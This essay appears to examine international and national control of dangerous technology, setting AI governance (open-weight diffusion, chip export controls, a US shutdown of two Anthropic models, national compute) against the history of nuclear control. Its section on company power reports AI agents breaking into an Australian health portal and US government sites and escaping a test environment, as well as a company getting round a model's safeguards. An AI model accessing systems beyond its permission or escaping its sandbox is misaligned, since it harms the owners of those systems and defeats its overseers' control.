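Mass surveillance is only one answer to a biological black ball, as another participant in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out. Very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger human immunity might also work. In the earlier calculation, a defence that makes 99 per cent of attempts fail lowers the risk as much as police who stop 99 per cent of them, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers.

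Defences can also arrive too late. Companies designed vaccines against Covid-19 within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators in Western countries did not authorise the first ones until December. Masks and air filters do not have to be designed for a particular pathogen, so they could protect people in the meantime if governments had stocked enough. Bostrom doubts that adequate protection against nuclear explosions is possible.

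He recommends trying to speed up the development of protective technologies and slow down that of dangerous ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. In biology, he suggests background checks in certain laboratories and licences for amateurs. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need their own synthesis machines. These measures cover only some of the possible dangers, but they affect thousands of people rather than billions, which makes them much easier to reconcile with a free society. Countries would still need common standards to stop customers from ordering from the least careful supplier.

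### How widely AI spreads dangerous abilities

AI might supply the skill that groups like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) notes that models spread cheaply once a developer has released their weights.

Open-weight AI models catch up with the best closed ones after a short delay. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. For each day, the researchers found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

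The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warned that private tests may overstate it because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can make them perform worse. Even if the gap is eight months, a company that withholds a dangerous model delays the public release of a similar one by less than a year, unless other developers hold back too.

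Open-weight models raise a version of the refusing-state problem. Chinese companies made several of the strongest ones in Epoch AI's data, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. If the United States banned the release of such models at home, anyone, including Americans, could still download the Chinese ones. Governments would need a common rule on which models developers may publish, but they could agree on one without creating a body with power to bind them.

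A model's test scores do not show whether it can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the companies' safety filters switched off. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

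Access to AI did not significantly raise the share who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without it), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

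The result counts against the claim that AI had already turned novices into capable virologists by mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, so the tasks were easier than making a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and tools may help more. An average can also hide how much AI helps the most able and determined few, which matters most for Bostrom's argument.

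The trial is a better guide to freely available AI than to the newest closed models. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which participants received near the end of the trial. If the index is a fair guide to usefulness in biology, people without training can now get roughly the same help that made little difference to participants in 2025. Models comparable to today's best closed ones may be free to download within a year, and the trial provides little evidence about how much those will help.

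Governments can still watch for biological weapons at some physical bottlenecks, such as laboratories and DNA suppliers, without watching everyone. Cyberattacks have fewer bottlenecks, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection, though so far they have been far less deadly than a pandemic could be. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. That gap gives defenders about half a year to find and repair weaknesses with the closed models before attackers can run similarly capable models on their own machines.

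## The argument that power passes to companies and leading states

Defenders get that half-year only if the companies that own the closed models give them early access. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, but gave a select group of companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. Some writers conclude from decisions like this that authority is passing to companies rather than to a shared body above the state. Others think it is gathering in the one or two states that can give those companies orders.

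### Companies as sovereigns

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection AI, made the best-known case for company power in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They wrote that outside China a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do, who could use them and where. In their view, governments could not write rules fast enough, and only the companies understood most of what they were building. They called this a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged to states.

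By 2025, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer described governments taking back control through export bans and industrial policy, while some American technology leaders tried to capture the state instead of escaping it. He expected power to centre on the United States, where companies and government were merging, and China, where companies served the Communist Party, with most other countries caught between them.

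The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, took up both ideas at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He said that power used to shift among countries but was now moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also warned that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. But if those two countries' governments can command the companies, most states have lost power to other states rather than to companies.

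"Sovereignty" is also a misleading word for what the companies have, and Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies may lack it in the traditional sense. They want companies to sign international agreements on AI but would leave governments a final veto over policy. Their underlying claim is that governments still have the right to decide but have lost much of their ability to do so. This resembles Herz's claim about missiles, except that a government can arrest the managers of a company within its borders.

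The veto would also weaken their own remedy, a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the body through which central banks and finance ministries watch for financial crises. The board would have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous published model or direct national authorities to do so. Such an order would be a binding decision, at level 4. But if every government could veto it, the board could only give advice, and a model might stay online in the one country that refused.

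### What the companies control

Governments owned the first dangerous nuclear technology. American law made the federal government the only owner of plutonium and enriched uranium in the country from 1946 until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and companies worked as its contractors. Private companies own the leading American AI models and most of the data centres that run them. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, a 2024 paper, also points to the fortunes of the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC, and treats governments' plans for digital sovereignty as a response to companies' central role.

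A company that owns something a government needs can influence what the government does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Musk later refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Bremmer thinks a president or a defence minister should make such a decision, not a private citizen. But the US Defense Department signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which gave it more say over the service. A government with enough money can often buy some of the control it lacks. Smaller countries may be unable to do this, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut them off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

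AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software and websites on their own, have created another problem. In June 2026 an agent that the American company OpenAI was testing got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed the breach in September. A government review later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

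In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that OpenAI knew about the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published its own procedure for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Australian case.

The breach is good evidence that a state may be unable to protect its systems alone. Australia had no part in the test and no inspectors at OpenAI, and for about three months its government did not know that it had anything to investigate. But the breach did not make OpenAI sovereign over Australia, just as it would not have made a foreign spy or a teenage hacker sovereign. The Australian government kept the right to investigate, prosecute and pass new laws. It lacked timely information, which it could have had if developers were required to report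 incidents and OpenAI's home government, or a shared body, was willing to enforce that requirement.

The incidents also suggest that companies have less control over AI than Bremmer and Suleyman assumed. OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. When a company's agents break into government websites without its knowledge, the government loses some control without the company gaining it.

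### Chip export controls

The American government has controlled AI companies mainly through export licences. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A Taiwanese manufacturer may therefore need permission from Washington to supply a Chinese customer, even if the chips never enter the United States.

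This works because so few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, notes in Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. A chip designer that broke the rules could not escape them by moving to a country with looser ones, because it would still need TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC would still need ASML's machines.

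Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has had to keep adjusting to these rules. It made a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell to China under the limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory and orders. In August the government agreed to grant licences if Nvidia handed over 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. So to sell the H20 in China, one of the world's most valuable companies needed permission from the US government and at least tolerance from the Chinese government.

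Chip controls have not stopped Chinese developers from making strong models. The developers used chips they had stockpiled, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, and they learned to get more out of limited computing power. Once they publish a model's weights, export officials in any country can no longer control where it spreads. Governments have therefore shown more control over chip companies than over the spread of AI.

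### How the US government shut down two models

In June 2026 the US government applied the same licensing power to AI models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model with safeguards against uses such as hacking, and Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Ross Douthat's column *Algorithmic war*, reprinted by DT Next, says that Amazon, an Anthropic investor and customer, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that the White House learned of it. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic did not, and says nobody told it why they had asked, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

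On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without an export licence. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

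Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* reported that Amazon's cloud service also cut off access in every region at Anthropic's request. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few known, minor flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

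Talks the following Monday ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July, but Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations.

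The order is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies hold sovereign power over AI. One letter, sent on a Friday evening, made a leading developer withdraw its best products worldwide within hours. Federal safety reviews of new models were voluntary at the time, but Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). For those 18 days, at least, the United States licensed AI models through a system that Congress had not created for that purpose.

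Bremmer and Suleyman's argument is stronger on expertise. The government could have the models switched off, but it needed Anthropic to improve their safeguards. It also seems to have acted on a warning from another company. Officials who depend on developers to find and fix dangers may ban a safe model or miss a dangerous one. Biometric Update notes that the order raised questions about the evidence behind it and how it could be reviewed.

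Foreign governments had no part in the decision, though it affected their citizens, companies and possibly their own offices. They depended on Anthropic, and so turned out to depend on the US government too. This fits much better with the view that AI concentrates power in leading states than with the view that companies are replacing those states.

### A company that refused its government

Companies can still resist their own government, especially in court. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reportedly refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. President Donald Trump also told other agencies to stop using its products.

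Anthropic brought two lawsuits. A federal judge paused Hegseth's designation in one case, but an appeals court refused to in the other, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Losing government business did not ruin the company. Prospect reports that it took market share from OpenAI in 2026 and may have attracted customers by standing up to Washington.

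The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a country is sovereign if its government lacks full access to the most powerful models, and whether its people remain sovereign if the government has it. A company that refuses to help with surveillance may protect citizens from their rulers, but the citizens did not elect the company and cannot vote it out. Dahl objected to leaving nuclear strategy to experts on similar grounds. In Anthropic's case, the dispute went to judges, who are part of the state. The limits on what the government could do to the company came from American law, not from any authority of the company's own.

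The government could go further and take over the developers, as it took charge of nuclear research in the 1940s. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" can be misleading. A government can leave the shares in private hands and still control who uses a model, who may work on it and when it goes on sale. In *Who Governs?*, a Hudson Institute analysis of machine sovereignty, Fried sees the events of 2026 as moving towards this kind of control, and adds that OpenAI accepted a government-supervised release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls could strengthen a few companies and US agencies without fixing the weak computer systems that attackers exploit.

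### The attempt to own computing power at home

Most governments have no leading AI company to command. According to GDN Online, an independent scientific report put the American share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries. This division is about as unequal as the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, although no treaty formalises it.

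Many governments have responded with national AI programmes. India is spending about $1.14 billion on its IndiaAI Mission, which combines public computing power with support for private companies that build models in Indian languages. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop models in Arabic. Though large for a ministry, these sums are small by the industry's standards. News Anyway reports that Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX, which also runs AI data centres, $1.25 billion a month, more than the entire budget of India's mission.

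A government that wants to own its computing power has to consider where the data centre is, who operates it and where the chips come from. A data centre on home soil is within reach of the local police and courts. But Singh and Sengupta point out that a law requiring companies to store data inside the country does not prevent foreigners from managing that data. A foreign operator's government may be able to give it orders, and if the chips come from abroad, another government may be able to stop the next delivery.

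The United Arab Emirates shows how far these can diverge. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American firms announced Stargate UAE, a very large group of data centres in Abu Dhabi.

| Part of Stargate UAE | Who provides it | Which government has a hold over it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42, in Abu Dhabi | The UAE |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle, both American | The UAE through local law, and the United States through its law on American companies |
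| Chips | Nvidia designs them in the United States and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan | The United States, through export licences |

The UAE could close the site, but it could not fill it with the best chips if the US government objected. Emirati government services also rely on a "sovereign cloud" from Core42, a subsidiary of G42, that uses Microsoft technology. Local control over the data may be quite strong, but the government still needs Microsoft to maintain and update much of the software.

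Washington has also built an alliance around this dependence. The UAE belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led framework that began in December 2025 and includes Japan, Britain and India. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that the framework makes access to chips, computing power and advanced models conditional on political alignment. While export controls keep technology from adversaries, Pax Silica gives the United States leverage over its partners, because they come to rely on a common supply chain. This transfers power to a leading state rather than to a body in which the members decide together.

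Singh and Sengupta try to measure a country's AI sovereignty with the formula S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N. D, C, M and N score the country's capacity, from 0 to 1, in data, compute, models and what they call norms, meaning how well its AI fits local languages and values. The weights add up to 1 and show how much the government cares about each. Extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. If a country's first billion dollars raised its compute score from 0 to 0.63, a second billion would raise it only to about 0.86. The model score gets a bonus when the data and compute scores are both high.

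The formula gives a sensible reason not to spend everything on data centres, but it doesn't account for the problem in Abu Dhabi. A billion dollars of imported chips raises the compute score as much as a billion dollars of domestically made chips, although a foreign government can stop only the imports. Adding up the four scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but a country with excellent data, its own power stations and no chips cannot run a large model. A country's protection against a cut-off probably depends more on its lowest score than on the weighted average.

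National computing power gives a state more a fallback than independence. Chips already delivered will usually keep working, so a country with its own data centres can run an open-weight model even if an American company withdraws its products. During the June shutdown, owning more chips would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic kept the weights to itself, but it would have helped a government switch to another model. That model might have been somewhat weaker and would quite possibly have been Chinese.

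Smaller countries may do better by sharing computing power. Participants at the summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI, paid for by governments, companies and charities, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Ten countries that cannot each afford a useful data centre might be able to afford one together, though they would still depend on imported chips. Unless one of them hosted and controlled the site, they would have to agree on who may use it and when, which could be a small start to shared authority.

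Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a company's models in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale, so a government would not need its own data centres to use the switch. The switch would help if a model bought by a Barbadian bank misbehaved. It would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because Australia was not the customer for that test. It also could not stop a foreign government from switching off a model that Barbados wanted to keep.

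### The White House accord

Three months after it stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners, the Trump administration took a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages the companies to keep internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained that this committee was each company's own board of directors. Trump called the accord "a form of protection", according to Görgen.

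Görgen thinks this turns the companies' self-regulation into state policy. No public authority receives the auditors' reports, and the accord contains no penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, to start by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents, something OpenAI had just done badly in Australia.

The American government had other options when it signed the accord. It had shut down two models in June, it controls the companies' chip exports, and Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory issues. The accord took away none of these powers. California also has binding rules for developers of frontier models, and a voluntary promise made in Washington does not repeal them. The government chose to leave most of the routine work to the companies, and it could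 change its mind.

But a government that delegates a task normally checks whether it is being done. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to evaluate one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, also had its own inspectors at the plants and could shut them down. The White House accord relies on companies to police themselves without a comparable agency to oversee them, so in daily supervision the government is much closer to withdrawing than to delegating.

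An emergency power is useful only if officials know there is an emergency. If auditors' reports go only to company boards, the government will have to rely on the companies themselves, their rivals and outside researchers to learn of a dangerous model. It could correct this fairly easily by requiring copies of the reports and hiring people who can understand them. The longer it waits, the more its legal authority over the companies will depend on what they choose to tell it.

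## What states gave up over nuclear weapons and what they kept

In 1946 the American government owned its atomic bombs and the plants that made their explosive material, so it did not have to rely on companies for information about its most dangerous technology. A group of its advisers nevertheless recommended that it hand the dangerous part of this work to an international body. States have since agreed mainly to inspection, which those advisers thought could not work on its own.

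### Why the advisers thought inspection would fail

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee on atomic energy, led by his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks, including visits to the uranium plants in Tennessee and the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, they produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

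Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by trying to design an inspection system and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not give security. The main difficulty was that making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making bomb material. A government allowed to mine uranium, enrich it and run large reactors for peaceful purposes could legally do most of what a bomb programme needed, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions at every stage.

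The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably even students. First-rate engineers were unlikely to want a job looking for bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own might also miss a new kind of factory, because its inspectors would not know what to look for. As long as governments competed, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

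The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments, universities and companies could still run less dangerous reactors under licence. This would make the inspectors' work much simpler, because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whether it supplied a reactor or a bomb.

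The plan called for international ownership of the dangerous materials, which is level 5. But the authority would have had no army able to defend its plants. The consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have clear warning and could take over similar plants on theirs. The plan ultimately depended on states' ability to arm themselves, as Deudney's union would.

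The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of uranium or plutonium to make it useless for bombs. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a state with enough skill could reverse the process. Less than two weeks after the government published the report, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had gathered some of the project's leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but nobody has found an equally good method for plutonium. The international authority would therefore have had to run many of the reactors that Barnard and colleagues hoped to leave to states.

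### Baruch on punishment and the veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his changes made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to business.

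Baruch left uranium mining and refining to private industry, under international licence or inspection. The consultants had considered this work too dangerous to leave outside the authority, so his change brought back part of the problem they had tried to solve. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including an atomic attack, and insisted that no country be able to veto Security Council action on atomic matters.

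Without the veto, even the permanent members would have been bound by decisions they opposed. But Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto mattered little in practice. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and they could do that without the Council's permission. They were probably right, since no Council vote could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Baruch had told Americans that giving up the veto was vital, however, which made it hard for him to compromise.

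### An order of steps that neither side trusted

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a treaty banning atomic weapons outright.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority runs them | Private companies run them under licence or inspection | Each state keeps its own |
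| First step | The authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up late, on a date still to be negotiated | The United States gives them up near the end | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Response to cheating | Other states act on the warning, alone or together | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the Council's veto remains |

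If the agreement had collapsed after its first few months, Baruch's plan would have left the United States with its bombs and the knowledge of where the Soviet Union's uranium was, while Gromyko's would have left it with no bombs and little idea of what the Soviet Union was building.

Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that Americans didn't know the state of its research or how much uranium it had. He said the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition to international control. Acheson's committee had deliberately left open when production would stop.

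The Americans would have taken some risks too. The committee estimated that revealing the secrets needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The Soviets doubted that the authority would be neutral. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any such organisation would in reality probably be American.

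In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked both the plan and Baruch personally at the United Nations. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten governments could not control Soviet uranium without Soviet consent, so the vote could not put the plan into effect. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow the same month.

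### Why the attempt failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. It still matters which were strongest, because different causes imply different things about whether the bomb had created real pressure for shared control.

Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union for military reasons as well as to defend sovereignty. A survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given American bomber crews a list of targets. If this was the main obstacle, the bomb created real pressure for shared control but also made it more dangerous for a weaker state to open its territory. Americans might have resisted inspection too, since the consultants expected them to find foreign inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would.

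The Soviet bomb programme suggests that the technology put more pressure on Stalin to catch up than to share control. He fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the American bomb project, passed secrets to Moscow. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. News of Soviet spying also reduced American support for shared control in February 1946, before Baruch presented his plan. Historians disagree about how much the news changed policy.

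Another explanation is that the Americans never meant their offer. This seems true of some of them. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves usually said a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report was apparently a sincere proposal, and Truman had been interested enough to allow an official one. Even the cynics thought voters expected an attempt. Public fear of the bomb therefore put some pressure on the government, which it could satisfy by negotiating without reaching an agreement.

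Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced a deal. Blaming the order of the steps is more hopeful, because it implies that a better plan could have succeeded, but any order would have favoured somebody when only one side had bombs. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, proposed a gentler sequence in November 1945. It began with shared basic research and moved on to inspections, but still left the American bombs until last.

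Later events support them. The gap between the United States and the Soviet Union narrowed after the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and each could eventually destroy the other's cities, yet neither put its bomb material under international ownership. This evidence is imperfect because years of secret production had by then made the stockpiles harder to check.

Rivalry between the two governments probably mattered more than any fault in the plan. In 1946 American cities were still safe from atomic attack, and the danger the consultants described was mostly a forecast. The United States itself had only about seven bombs that January, though one military plan from that month assumed 196. American leaders took the future danger seriously enough to propose something radical, but they would not give up their lead first. Judgements about Moscow are less certain because historians have written much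 less about the Soviet side.

### The IAEA and its safeguards

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of international ownership on a much smaller scale. He proposed that governments contribute some of their nuclear material to an agency that would distribute it for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the large fuel bank he had described. It does own one reserve in Kazakhstan, which holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. Members can buy this uranium if their usual suppliers cut them off.

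The agency's main work became safeguards. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. The operator of each site records everything that arrives, leaves or changes form, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. At the end of an accounting period, they calculate:

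material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 89, they have to explain the missing kilogram, which may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. In its safeguards work, the IAEA assumes that somebody could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction.

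Accounting alone could still miss a slow theft from a large plant, a problem that worried the consultants in 1946. If a factory separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency assumes is enough for a bomb. Cameras, seals and frequent checks reduce this risk.

The IAEA's board of 35 member states can find by majority vote that a government has broken its safeguards agreement. The accused government cannot block the finding, so the board has slightly more authority than an ordinary intergovernmental body. But it has few ways to make a government comply. It can cut off the agency's help and report the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

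### Two classes of state

Most governments accept these inspections because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which sets different rules for two classes of member. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five allow international inspections only at civilian sites they agree to open.

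More than 180 states have therefore accepted level 3 and given up the right to build the most powerful weapon available. The states that already had it made a promise that nobody can enforce. The treaty lets members leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. They had been checking the material Iraq declared and had little right to look elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and collect dust that may contain traces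 of secret work. The protocol remedies some of the weaknesses the consultants saw in inspection, but each government can decide whether to sign it.

Members of the NPT hold a review conference about every five years, which can criticise the nuclear states but cannot order them to disarm. They try to agree on a final document by consensus, but failed in 2015 and again in 2022, when Russia objected to passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which the Russian army had seized. The next conference was due in New York in April and May 2026.

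Euratom's powers over civilian industry go beyond its formal ownership of the material. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can withdraw its material or put the company under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company under administration after the company mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States. This is binding authority at level 4, though the states that gave it to the Commission were already allies.

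### Inspection between rivals

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check missile limits by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything the satellites were used to check. The missile agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, rather than warheads.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They also let each other's inspectors into their bases. For 13 years, Americans could keep a permanent team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Stalin had refused far less intrusive inspections. The treaty reached level 3 without creating any body above the two states, because the inspectors worked for their own governments. The United States accused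 Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in August 2019.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules, and let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

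Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. That would have been a level 2 promise, without inspections inside the bases. In November 2026 Trump said he would discuss nuclear disarmament during a visit to China, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

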